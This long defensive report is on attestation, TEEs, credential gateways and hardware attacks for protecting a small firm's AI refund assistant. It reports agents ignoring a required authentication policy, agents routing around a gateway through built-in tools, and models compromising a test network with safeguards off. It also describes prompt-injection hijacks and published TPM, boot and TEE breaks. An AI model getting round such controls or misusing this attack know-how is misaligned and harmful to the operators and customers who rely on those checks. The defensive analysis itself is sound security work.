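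They also warn that an agent able to run commands inside the enclave might bypass the wrapper. They suggest letting developers load only text, such as prompts, after the measurement. That would suit a chatbot but rule out an assistant that writes its own tools, unless those tools ran somewhere else.

The firm could make this design more useful by having the wrapper enforce a simpler rule, such as a 50-euro limit on refunds. A classifier can misclassify a harmful sentence, but a program can compare a refund with the limit without error. Proof that this program ran would show the payment company that no refund above the limit got through the wrapper.

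### Action records, memory and the rest of the agent

A payment company may later want evidence about a particular refund. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* proposes tying each record of an agent's action to a TPM quote. The TPM signs a hash of the action's outcome together with the verifier's nonce, so nobody can attach the same quote to a different outcome.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* reports a test with four cases. The verifier accepted a fresh quote from an unchanged machine and rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine quote. It marked a quote "contested" after the measurement representing the model was changed, and marked a replayed old quote "expired". The test used a software TPM, an invented action record and a stand-in for the model's hash, so it shows that the protocol can work but gives no evidence about the security of real hardware.

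The scheme shows separately whether someone had authorised each action and whether the machine was in the expected state. An investigator would look first for refunds that the log lists as authorised but that came from a "contested" machine, because the log itself may be false in those cases.

Attestation can protect an agent's memory from the company that hosts it. *MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory service that runs inside TEEs and is shared by several agents. Disks outside the TEEs hold only encrypted data. The master key stays with the user or comes from a procedure tied to the TEE's attestation, and hardware seals the data-encryption keys so that the service can restart. With 10,000 documents, 50,000 emails and a million stored facts, the AMD version was less than 20% slower than the same system without a TEE.

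*MemTrust* is designed to protect against an untrusted cloud provider. If the firm rented its server, the host's staff could not read the note about how Hartley pays or edit it unnoticed. But if a fraudster persuaded the assistant to save the false note about Mercers, *MemTrust* would encrypt it and store it as securely as the others.

Each of these systems protects some part of an agent, and nobody appears to have combined them. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) examined seven systems that use TEEs for language models or agents. They judged that two fully protect tool calls against a malicious host, one fully protects the confidentiality of memory, and none fully ensures that evidence is fresh or prevents leaks through side channels such as timing. They found no established framework that covers an agent from end to end. A firm that wants one today has to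 assemble it from separate parts, and is most likely to make mistakes where it connects them.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

A tool usually gets its access from a credential. The assistant can look up orders because it has a password for the order database. If the assistant can read the file containing that password, removing the database from its list of tools achieves little, because the assistant could still connect from the command line.

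If the firm seals the refund credential, the server's own TPM checks the software measurements. The firm then has to reseal the credential after every approved change to the measured software.

A remote key service does the same job from outside. *Securing the Agentic Future*, from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes TEEs, recommends such services for agents' credentials. Amazon has offered such a service for ordinary cloud servers since September 2025. Before then, according to AWS (2025), customers could configure a server to keep out their own administrators but could not verify that a given server was configured that way.

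AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes the procedure. The firm builds a system image, computes its reference measurements, and writes them into the policy of a key held by Amazon's key service. It encrypts the refund credential with that key. When the server starts, it creates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in a signed attestation document, which it sends with its request to decrypt the credential. If the measurements in the document match the policy, the service decrypts the credential and encrypts its response with the server's public key, so that no one who intercepts the response can read it.

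A key service with excellent cryptography can still release a key to an altered server if it checks too few measurements. Miggo's *GHSA xrv8 2pf5 f3q7* reproduces a GitHub security advisory about Amazon's tool for computing reference measurements, which left out the register that records changes to the kernel's start-up options. With secure boot off, someone who controlled the customer's account could use those options to turn off the integrity check on the root file system without changing the register for the boot program. A key policy that checked only the boot program's register would have released the key to the altered server. The fix was to add the missing register to the policy, or to require secure boot and check that it was on.

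After a successful release, the runtime has the credential. If an attacker then takes over the assistant with a malicious email, they can use the credential through the assistant and may be able to copy it for use elsewhere. The firm can limit how long the attacker can use the credential by making it expire after an hour. It can almost entirely remove the risk of copying by never giving the credential to the agent's machine.

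### Authorising each call on another machine

Most agents call a service directly once they have its password. A gateway on another machine can instead hold the password, examine every call and forward only those its rules permit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that reads need authorisation as well as writes. Without authorisation for reads, an assistant could look up every customer's address for a stranger.

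*Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines the decision as a function:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the proposed call, P describes the agent and its limits, and Π is the set of rules. D is the decision (allow, deny or escalate to a person), and L is a signed log entry. The same inputs must always give the same decision, so no language model may help make it. If the rules are unavailable or the agent's credentials have expired, the decision must be to deny.

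Some evidence supports keeping language models out of the verification process. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes an experiment in which two agents were supposed to authenticate each other. In one run, they agreed to authenticate only one of them, although their policy required both. The experimenters think the models treated the policy as negotiable.

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, built a gateway of this kind and tested it. It identifies the person behind each request, because an attacker can easily write "the owner has approved this" in an email. Each user has a secret key, and the user's software attaches a tag to every message:

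tag = HMAC_k(user, session, H(message), nonce, time)

The gateway accepts a message only if the tag is correct, the nonce is new and the time is within 300 seconds. Every tool call must then cite the latest accepted message. The gateway looks up the user's role and checks the details of the call, such as the recipient of an email, against rules that the agent can't read or change. It also limits how often each tool may run. After the gateway approves a call, an optional broker replaces a placeholder in it with the real credential.

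Kodathala ran eight attack scenarios five times each on 15 models. Among the models that completed all eight, the share of scenarios in which a model refused every time ranged from 38% to 100%. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. The test assigned the attacker a role that was not allowed to use those tools, so the gateway's rules were certain to block the calls, as Kodathala acknowledges. The test still shows that, with the gateway, the outcome no longer depends on which model the operator picks.

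A second test, on simulated banking tasks, is closer to the firm's problem. The malicious text arrived while the agent was working for a legitimate user, so checking the user's identity couldn't help. The gateway blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker, because the recipients were not on a list of known payees or the calls broke other rules. It also blocked one genuine payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%. Neither model fell for an attack without the gateway, so in this test the gateway reduced task completion without preventing any attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

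Most of the assistant's work starts with emails from customers, who have no keys, so the firm would have to give the assistant its own role with narrow permissions and use signed messages only for staff requests. Most of the protection would come from the rules on amounts and recipients.

Kodathala tested two agent runtimes with their built-in command-line, file and web tools left on. The models used those tools for the sensitive actions and never called the gateway. A scan of the runtime's settings can find built-in tools that overlap with the gateway. A stronger measure is to place the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. Kodathala considers the broker the strongest remedy, because an agent that bypasses the gateway has no credential to use.

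The firm needs attestation for rules that depend on information only the runtime has, such as which email was open when the assistant requested a refund. The gateway treats the whole agent machine as untrusted, so it can rely on that information only if it has evidence that the runtime is genuine. A 50-euro limit doesn't require attestation because it doesn't depend on such information.

### Asking a person on a separate device

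For refunds above 50 euros, the gateway can ask someone at the firm to approve the payment on a phone. The request should go straight from the gateway to the phone and show the amount and recipient taken from the tool call. If it went through the assistant's chat window, a hijacked assistant could describe the refund falsely, and modified software on the server could report an approval that nobody gave.

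This works while requests are few. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) judge in *AI Identity* that an existing protocol for asking users through a separate channel cannot keep up with autonomous agents. *Who Governs the Machine?* warns that attackers may flood reviewers with requests until they stop reading them. An employee who gets four requests a day will probably look at each one. If there are 100, it makes sense to raise the limit or hire someone, and the gateway should cap how many the assistant can send.

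### When the settings file changes

Suppose an attacker gets past the file locks and changes one line in the settings file, so that refunds need approval only above 5,000 euros. What happens next depends on how the firm releases the refund credential.

| After the change | Credential released once, at start-up | Credential renewed every hour after a new attestation | Credential held by a gateway with its own 50-euro rule |
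|---|---|---|---|
| A 400-euro refund at 10:05 | Goes through | Goes through | Waits for a person |
| The same refund at 11:05 | Goes through | Fails, because the credential has expired and the verifier refuses a new one | Waits for a person |
| The next restart | The server gets no credential | The server gets no credential | No effect on the 50-euro rule |

The first arrangement assumes that the server measures the settings file once, before it starts the runtime. If the firm restarts the server monthly, an attacker may have weeks before the server measures the file again.

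For the second, Linux has to measure the file again when the runtime reopens it, which IMA can do. The verifier also has to read IMA's log rather than just compare the register with a fixed value, because the register's value depends on the order of the measurements and programs don't always open files in the same order. If the runtime rereads its settings only at start-up, the new limit won't take effect until then, and the attacker gains nothing by waiting.

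The third arrangement is the simplest to reason about, because the assistant's copy of the limit no longer matters. It works for rules the firm can express in terms of a single call. A rule about tone or honesty has to stay in the instruction file, where only measurement can help.

When a check fails, the firm can reduce the assistant's access instead of shutting it down, which Birkholz and colleagues mention as one response to a machine that cannot be verified. If the refund and database credentials require attestation but the mail password doesn't, the assistant could still tell customers that someone will get back to them. The firm should then treat the assistant's emails with some suspicion, since the same attacker may have changed more than one line.

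If an employee raises the limit to 60 euros without first giving the verifier the new reference value, the assistant loses its refund tool, just as it would if an attacker had made the edit. None of the arrangements in the table reacts to a false note in the memory file.

### A correct measurement of a flawed program

Attestation shows which program started, but not whether that program works correctly. If the approved runtime has a bug that skips the approval step for refunds in dollars, every server running it will still pass attestation. Forough and colleagues make the same point about models whose weights someone poisoned before the measurement.

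Carefully examining conventional software before approving it can reveal much of what it will do. *Who Governs the Machine?* observes that if a program is fixed and always follows the same path, attesting the program amounts to attesting its behaviour. An agent doesn't meet that condition. With the same runtime, model and settings, it can refund an honest customer on Monday and a fraudster on Tuesday because the emails were different.

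Attestation is still useful for agents. An operator who tests an agent for a month learns something about that particular combination of runtime, model and instructions. Outsiders need attestation to know whether the same combination is now running. If it is, they can rely on the tests as far as the tests were sound.

### Changes after the measurement

A nonce proves that a quote's signature is new, but the measurements in the quote may be old. If the server measured its software when it started in March, a quote signed in June still reports the March values. Birkholz and colleagues say the signer is responsible for making sure that old values are still accurate. They add that a machine's state can always change just after it produces its evidence.

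More frequent checks help only if there are new measurements to check. With IMA, an hourly quote can reveal a changed file, but not an attack that alters only the runtime's working memory.

A restart clears the altered code, and hardware can force one. *RFC 9334* describes a watchdog, a timer in a protected component such as a TPM, that restarts the machine unless it regularly receives fresh evidence of good health. It was meant to counter malware that prevents a device from restarting to install updates. At the firm, it would also restart a server that an attacker had cut off from the verifier. However, a network failure at the verifier would restart a healthy assistant too.

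### Permitted tools and harmful uses

If an agent's tools are fixed when it starts, its list of tools can be part of the measurement. *Who Governs the Machine?* suggests this as a speculative way to prove that an agent has certain tools and no others during a session.

A correct list can still allow a lot of harm. Suppose the assistant may refund up to 50 euros without approval, and a fraudster persuades it to make 40 refunds of 49 euros. The firm loses 1,960 euros, although each call is within the rules. Kodathala lists such sequences among the things the gateway doesn't prevent. The firm can limit the loss with a rule about totals. For example, allowing only ten unapproved refunds a day would cap the loss at 490 euros a day. But the firm won't think of a suitable total for everything. An assistant that may read the order database and send email can leak the customer list using two tools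 it needs for its ordinary work.

If the firm's measured list of tools includes a general command line, the payment company can learn very little from it about what the assistant can do, even though the list is accurate. The list might be "mail, order database, command line", but the assistant can use the command line to write new programs, fetch files from the web and contact any service the server can reach.

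If the assistant must have a general command line, the firm should attest which account the command line runs under, which network addresses it can reach and which credentials are on the machine. These limits stay the same whatever commands the assistant runs. This assistant needs only its restart script, so the firm can remove the command line.

### A verifier that nobody runs

This depends on someone operating the verifier, keeping its reference values current and refusing access when a check fails. Amazon's key service can act as the verifier for keys it holds. According to AWS, a payment company that wants to do its own checks on the firm's server must build its own system to receive and check the documents.

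If a customer creates a key without writing a policy, AWS's key service supplies a default one that gives the customer's account full access and requires no attestation. Prowler, a tool that scans cloud accounts for mistakes, rates the missing condition as a high-severity fault for keys meant for enclaves, because anyone with permission to decrypt can then use the key from any machine. *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves*, from the confidential-computing software vendor Anjuna, also warns that if the key's policy lets the account's general permission system grant access, any administrator of that system can write a rule that bypasses the attestation condition.

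None of these faults would interrupt the assistant's work. The server would keep producing correct evidence, the key service would keep releasing the credential, and everyone would assume that the evidence was the reason for the release. By contrast, people notice at once when an update changes a measurement and the assistant stops working. The quickest repair is to delete the condition from the policy, and whoever does so may never put it back.

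The firm can check whether attestation protects the refund credential by changing one harmless line in a test server's settings file and restarting the server. If the server still gets the credential, the attestation is not protecting it. The firm should repeat the test after every change to the key's policy, and also try requesting the credential from an ordinary laptop.

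## How the hardware itself has been broken

The locks described so far all depend on the security chip, the processor and the firmware working as their makers say. Researchers have broken all three at some point. With an agent, the danger depends mostly on the access the attack requires. A hijacked assistant can run commands on the firm's server but can't open the case, so the firm worries less about an attack that needs a soldering iron than about one that needs a short program. The payment company has to consider that the firm itself might cheat, so it may rank these attacks in the opposite order.

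### With an ordinary account

The best-known attacks that need only an ordinary user account are on TPMs. In *TPM-FAIL* (2019), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues measured how long TPMs took to produce signatures. The times varied slightly with the secret key, which let the researchers recover a signing key from Intel's firmware TPM in 4 to 20 minutes, depending on the attacker's access. (A firmware TPM is a program inside the processor that does the work of a separate chip.) Across a fast network, they recovered a server's key in five hours. An attacker who recovers the key that signs quotes can produce a valid quote for any software. Intel and the maker of a second affected TPM issued fixed versions.

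Another flaw came from the sample code that the Trusted Computing Group publishes for TPM makers. According to AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata*, an ordinary program could trigger it by sending malicious commands and might then read data stored in the TPM or make the TPM unavailable. AMD believes the firmware TPMs on its platforms are affected.

The firm can reduce its exposure to both flaws at no cost by letting only root and the attestation program use the device file through which Linux presents the TPM. The assistant has no reason to open that file. With this restriction, a hijacked assistant would have to become root before it could send the TPM anything. It could still try to time signatures from outside, but that attack is harder.

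### With administrator rights

BlackLotus, the malware that NSA describes, needed administrator rights to install itself. The security company ESET analysed it in March 2023 and reported that criminals had been selling it for $5,000 since at least October 2022. It worked on fully updated Windows 11 machines with secure boot switched on, because it used an old Windows boot program that had a known flaw and a valid signature. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022. A further fix in May 2023 could also block the old boot programs, but administrators had to turn on the blocking by hand because it also stops older recovery disks from starting.

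In January 2025, ESET reported another flawed boot program, this one in recovery tools from several software companies, and in June the firmware security company Binarly reported one in a tool for updating firmware. Both let an administrator run unsigned code before the operating system started, and both carried signatures that most PCs accept. Microsoft added both programs to the deny list, so they still work only on machines with an outdated list.

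The firm's Linux server is exposed too. Shim usually depends on the same Microsoft certificate as those two programs, so the firm can't remove the certificate unless it enrols its own keys. It should at least confirm that updates to the deny list reach the server, because an ordinary software update may not include them.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret from which AMD's Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. They did it entirely in software, on a machine with an EPYC 7413 processor. An attacker with this secret can forge a valid attestation report for any firmware version.

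AMD had designed its attestation keys so that breaking old firmware would not compromise newer versions. In simplified form, the chip starts with a root secret s_255 and repeatedly hashes it:

s_{i−1} = H(s_i)

Firmware with security version v receives only s_v, which determines the key that signs its reports. Suppose version 9 fixes a flaw in version 8. Someone who takes over version 8 learns s_8 and can calculate s_7, but would have to reverse the hash function to get s_9. A verifier can therefore require a signature made with version 9's key. But someone who has s_255 can hash it 246 times to get s_9 and forge a report that the verifier cannot tell from a genuine one.

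The attacker needs root access on the host and the ability to put older firmware on the server's flash chip. Shen and Qin told AMD about the first half of the attack in January 2026 and the second half in April. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first half a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021, and says it is not possible on firmware from version MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. This addresses attackers who can't replace the current firmware, but it is less convincing against the attacker in the paper, who can reinstall the old version. Stopping that attacker requires preventing the downgrade, which a write-protected flash chip might do.

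Several of the fixes Shen and Qin propose would change the boot ROM or the circuitry, which nobody can do to a chip already in a server. The researchers have also published their code, so repeating the attack takes much less skill than inventing it did. The safest course for the payment company would be to refuse all reports from Milan processors, the only generation on which the paper demonstrates the attack.

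Most flaws of this kind have been fixed with ordinary updates. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google discovered in February 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure hash when checking signatures on microcode, the low-level code inside the processor, so someone could load a malicious version. Shen and Qin report that AMD has since issued updates. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that let attackers run code in the firmware behind its TEEs, which the company fixed in releases between November 2025 and January 2026. Bulletins from February (AMD, 2026) and May (AMD, 2026) cover further flaws that a privileged attacker could use, with firmware updates for each group. A verifier can require the updated version, which is much of the reason for reporting versions.

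In attacks on a TEE, "administrator" means the administrator of the host. If the firm rents a protected virtual machine, an assistant that becomes root inside it still has no rights over the host and would have to break out of the virtual machine before trying any of these attacks. If the assistant runs directly on the firm's own server, becoming root gives it root on the host. Running the assistant in a virtual machine therefore keeps it further from the hardware, even when nobody asks for attestation.

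### With a signing key

Someone with the right signing key doesn't need a hardware flaw. In July 2024, Binarly disclosed PKfail, which affected hundreds of computer models. Their makers had shipped them with a test platform key, the key that controls changes to secure boot's lists. The firmware supplier had labelled the test key "DO NOT TRUST", and its private half had leaked. Anyone with the private half and administrator rights could approve their own boot software. The fix is new firmware or a new platform key, so models that no longer receive updates stay exposed unless their owners replace the key. The firm can check whether its server is affected in a minute by reading the name on the platform key.

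In 2023, thieves published files stolen from the computer maker MSI. Binarly found that the files included the private keys for Intel Boot Guard on 116 MSI products. Boot Guard checks the first firmware the processor loads, using a key whose hash is stored permanently in the hardware. Owners of those machines could install new firmware but could not make the hardware reject the stolen key.

To exploit these leaks, an attacker only needs to find the files. A hijacked assistant with web access could do that as easily as a person could.

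### With physical access

A TEE encrypts its memory, so someone who connects a probe to the memory chips should see only meaningless data. In October 2025, three sets of findings showed that a cheap device placed between the processor and its memory could undermine this protection.

Researchers at KU Leuven and colleagues in Birmingham built the Battering RAM device for less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. It can stay inactive until its owner switches it on. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it can then corrupt or replay encrypted memory, and that the attack affects Intel's SGX (an older kind of TEE that protects part of a program) and AMD's SEV-SNP on machines with DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek reports that the same researchers had earlier broken AMD's protections with $10 of equipment in an attack called BadRAM. AMD introduced countermeasures against parts of that attack, but Battering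 RAM gets around the start-up check.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, read encrypted traffic on DDR4 machines. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the devices used in WireTap and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000.

The WireTap researchers then extended their work to the newer DDR5 memory in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues). They built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's status check rated as fully up to date, and could use it to sign reports for TEEs that did not exist. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running work on Nvidia graphics processors without any protection, and extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors.

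The common weakness is that current server processors encrypt memory deterministically. If d is the data, a its address and k the secret key, the memory holds

C = E_k(a, d)

The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. An observer can't read the data directly but can see when a value repeats, which can reveal a secret if the program handles it in a regular pattern. *TEE.fail* explains that Intel's earlier version for personal computers did not have this weakness. Intel gave up the stronger encryption method when it raised the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that a fix requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, and Intel has told the researchers that it can't fix current chips with a microcode update.

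AMD and Intel both consider these attacks outside the protection they promise. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, but leaves the company's earlier position on physical attacks unchanged.

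TPMs have physical weaknesses too. Shen and Qin cite a 2023 attack, which required opening the machine, on the firmware TPMs in AMD's consumer processors. In 2024 a hardware researcher known as stacksmashing used a device costing less than $10 to read a laptop's disk key in 43 seconds, as it passed from a separate TPM chip to the processor. A start-up PIN would have prevented this, but a PIN doesn't suit a server that has to restart unattended. The firm's practical protection is a locked room, or an encrypted connection between the TPM and the processor.

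### When "out of scope" is a good enough answer

If the firm rents a TEE from a large cloud provider, an attacker has to get past the data centre's guards, open the right server and fit a device without anyone noticing. *TEE Anchor* acknowledges that such data centres resist these attacks better. The makers' position is reasonable there, provided the payment company trusts the provider's staff and knows the server is in that building.

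The payment company can't reasonably rely on a TEE under a desk at the firm to protect it from the firm. The attack in *TEE.fail* needed control of the machine's operating system and physical access to its memory. An agent lacks the physical access and a burglar usually lacks the administrator's password, but the owner has both. For less than $1,000, a dishonest owner could remove the 50-euro limit and keep sending reports that it was in force.

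The damage also extends beyond one machine, because Chuang and colleagues could use the extracted key to sign forged reports on any processor. A verifier that accepts every genuine Intel processor therefore relies on the honesty of everyone who owns one. The researchers also obtained the master key of a blockchain called Secret by attacking a single node, since all its members kept the same key in their TEEs. An operator who runs many agents should therefore avoid giving them one shared key.

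After the disclosure, several blockchain projects began checking where a TEE is located or accepting only processors on an approved list. Either check would stop a stranger from using a key extracted from their own processor. But the list doesn't protect the payment company from the firm if the firm's own processor is on it. The payment company would do better to accept only machines in data centres that the firm doesn't control, or to enforce the refund limit itself.

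An agent with email and a budget could in principle ask a person to fit such a device. There appears to be no published case of this, and the person would still need physical access to the hardware.

| Break | Published | Access needed | Attacker's cost | Maker's answer and present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM-FAIL | November 2019 | Ordinary account, or a fast network in one case | None | Fixed versions available |
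| BlackLotus | March 2023 | Administrator | $5,000 for the malware | Old boot programs work where nobody has blocked them |
| PKfail | July 2024 | Leaked key and administrator | None | New firmware, where the maker still supplies it |
| BadRAM | December 2024 | Physical | $10 | AMD has countermeasures for parts of it |
| Flawed signed boot programs | January and June 2025 | Administrator | None | On the deny list; work where the list is old |
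| Battering RAM | October 2025 | Physical | About $50 | Out of scope; affects DDR4 machines |
| WireTap | October 2025 | Physical | Up to $1,000 | Out of scope; affects DDR4 machines |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical and administrator | Under $1,000 | Out of scope; no fix for current processors |
| Milan root secret | May 2026 | Host administrator who can install old firmware | No special equipment | AMD says newer firmware prevents the first half |

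### When the agent is good at finding flaws

The sorting by access assumes that an assistant in an ordinary account stays there. A model that can find new flaws might give itself more access, and the evidence that some models can do this became much stronger in 2026.

On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. The network's designers had followed many standard defensive practices and had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).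 The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the public versions may refuse such work. The network was smaller than most company networks and had automated defences, but no real users and no security staff watching it. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models had no login credentials or internet connection, but in effect started with an attacker's foothold in the network.

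That error makes the test a worse measure of outside break-ins but more relevant to the firm, because a hijacked assistant already has an account on the server and a connection to the order database, and nobody at a small firm watches the logs at night either.

Zero Energy was a test of a company network, so it doesn't show that a model can break a TPM or a TEE. The work behind the Milan attack gives some idea of what that would involve. AMD had mentioned the underlying flaw in a 2021 bulletin without technical details, and nobody knew whether it was exploitable. Shen and Qin went through old bulletins, reverse-engineered the firmware and found a way to exploit the flaw. None of this required touching the chip. A capable model could try the same with hundreds of other bulletins, so a maker can no longer expect a vague description to keep a flaw from being exploited for five years.

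Defenders are finding more flaws too. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in a speech that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026, and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (reported in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The kernel project counts almost any bug that might affect security, so most of these flaws would not give an assistant root access. But an assistant needs only one that does, and a server that restarts once a month spends weeks running a kernel with publicly known flaws.

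So far, attackers have mostly used old weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November the NCSC said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, but that none of the weaknesses used was new. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer. In most of those cases, they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An assistant trying to escape its account will probably find a forgotten password before it finds a flaw in the processor. Removing stray credentials from the server costs less than a TEE and should come first.

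Against a skilled agent, locks held by outside companies also deserve the most trust. File permissions, AppArmor and the immutable flag all depend on one kernel, so a single kernel flaw can defeat them together. Defeating a locked backup at Amazon or a refund limit at the payment company requires a separate break-in. A gateway on a second machine inside the firm helps less than it may seem, because the models in Zero Energy worked their way through a network, so that machine should accept only tool calls from the assistant.

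A write-protect pin on the flash chip is still useful because a model can't press a physical switch, however skilled it is. On hardware that has one, the pin also blocks the firmware downgrade that the Milan attack depends on.

### If the signatures themselves fail

Secure boot, signed system images, TPM quotes and TEE reports all depend on digital signatures. An attacker who broke a signature algorithm could sign their own kernel for every machine that relies on that algorithm, whereas a flaw in one program would give them control of only that program.

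In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, new algorithms that rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards earlier, in the first half of 2027. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

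The statement doesn't name an algorithm, so the firm can't tell from it whether the signatures in its server are affected. On 2 December, US agencies had issued two notices about the discoveries. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the NSA, in its own notice, called them a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, while three agencies said in the other that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

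SLH-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, gets its security from ordinary hash functions, and some versions use SHA-256. If the standard is unaffected, SHA-256 is presumably still secure in that role. The parts of the firm's set-up that rely on hashes without signatures could then still work. The TPM could withhold a sealed key from a changed kernel, and dm-verity could detect a changed block, as long as the root hash came from a trustworthy place. A keyed hash on the assistant's memory log would also remain useful.

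Secure boot most often uses RSA signatures. An RSA key is secure only while nobody can find the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. In 2020, researchers found the two prime factors of RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number.

Secure boot normally uses 2,048-bit keys. For a number N, the work that the best published method needs grows roughly as

exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

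By this formula, factoring a 1,024-bit key takes about 200 times as much work as factoring RSA-250, and a 2,048-bit key about 230 billion times as much. The published method therefore doesn't threaten the firm's secure boot keys, but the formula wouldn't apply to a better method.

When an attestation algorithm is broken, stored records are affected differently from new approvals. The payment company can switch to a new algorithm and reject the old one from that day, and refunds it approved earlier are unaffected. But if it keeps signed records of the assistant's actions for a dispute years later, those records lose their value as evidence, because someone who can forge the old signatures could produce different records with earlier dates. The company could prevent this by keeping a copy in write-once storage, or by signing the records again with a new algorithm before the old one fails.

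### Replacing a key that is built into the hardware

The secure boot lists on the firm's server are in flash memory, and the owner can replace the keys in them. But the chip often holds the key that checks the first firmware, or that key's hash, in read-only memory or in fuses, which are tiny links that the maker can burn once to record a bit permanently. Designers put the key there so that an attacker with root can't replace it, but this also means that the maker can't replace it after a theft like the one at MSI.

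A careful designer can include several signing keys and a fuse to disable each one. If a key leaks, the maker signs new firmware with the next key and burns the fuse for the old one. This doesn't help when the signature algorithm itself is broken, because all the keys use the same algorithm, and the code that checks signatures is in ROM and can't be changed to use a different one.

The maker could have the old ROM check a small second program that then checks everything else with a post-quantum algorithm. This protects the later stages from someone who can forge signatures only on those stages. It doesn't protect against someone who can forge the second program's signature and write to the flash chip. So an old server whose signature algorithm has failed could still get some protection from its write-protect pin, although nobody could verify its firmware by signature.

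New hardware can use post-quantum signatures from the start, and the change began with firmware because firmware stays in use so long. In 2022, the NSA published a schedule asking the makers of US national security systems to prefer such signatures for software and firmware by 2025 and to use nothing else by 2030. It recommended two algorithms, LMS and XMSS, that rely only on hash functions. Their signing keys can sign only a limited number of times, and the signer must never use the same part of a key twice. A firmware maker that signs a few releases a year can work within these limits, but a TPM that signs quotes all day needs a different kind of signature.

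The size of post-quantum signatures is another obstacle. An RSA signature with a 2,048-bit key takes 256 bytes. A signature from ML-DSA, NIST's general-purpose post-quantum standard, takes 3,309 bytes at the middle security level, and the smallest SLH-DSA signature takes 7,856. The extra bytes hardly matter for a kernel on disk, but they are a problem for a security chip with little memory.

In 2022, Infineon introduced a TPM that checks its firmware updates with XMSS but still signs quotes with older algorithms. Version 1.85 of the TPM specification later added ML-DSA, so chips built to it can sign quotes with a post-quantum key. OpenTitan, an open design for a root-of-trust chip, can check its start-up code with SLH-DSA.

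None of this changes a server the firm already owns. Its bootloader and kernel may get post-quantum signatures in an update, if the firmware can check them. Its TPM may not have room for the new algorithms, and its boot ROM will keep the old algorithm until the firm replaces the machine. For the next server, the firm should ask which algorithm checks the first firmware, because that is the only one a later update can't improve.

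## Allowing the changes that are wanted, and choosing who holds the key

A bug fix for the firm's runtime, a new tool and a corrected refund rule all have to get past the same signature checks and read-only image that keep an attacker out. The firm therefore needs a procedure for letting approved changes in and has to decide who may approve them.

### A signed update, step by step

The Update Framework (TUF) is a published specification for delivering software updates safely. It covers everything up to the point where the server has a trusted file, and leaves installation to the operator's own software. TUF works with any kind of file, so the firm could use it for an instruction file or a tool as well as the runtime.

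TUF divides the signing among four sets of keys. The firm uses the targets keys to sign a list of approved files, with each file's size and hash. It uses the snapshot keys to sign the version numbers of all such lists, so that nobody can combine an old list with a new one. An automated process regularly uses the timestamp key to sign the hash of the latest snapshot, which shows that the information is recent. The firm needs the root keys only to change which other keys the server trusts.

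The firm can also limit a key to certain files. The support manager could then sign changes to the instruction file, but the server would reject a new runtime signed only by the manager.

TUF covers the first two steps below. The other four are common practice on phones and embedded devices.

1. Sign. The firm builds the new image and signs the list that contains its hash, using as many keys as its rules require. These keys should be offline.
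2. Check. The server looks for new root keys, then checks the timestamp, the snapshot and the list of files. Each needs enough valid signatures, an expiry date in the future and a version number no lower than the one the server already trusts. The server then downloads the image and compares its hash with the signed one.
3. Install to a spare copy. The server has room for two system images and writes the new one over the idle one, while the assistant keeps working.
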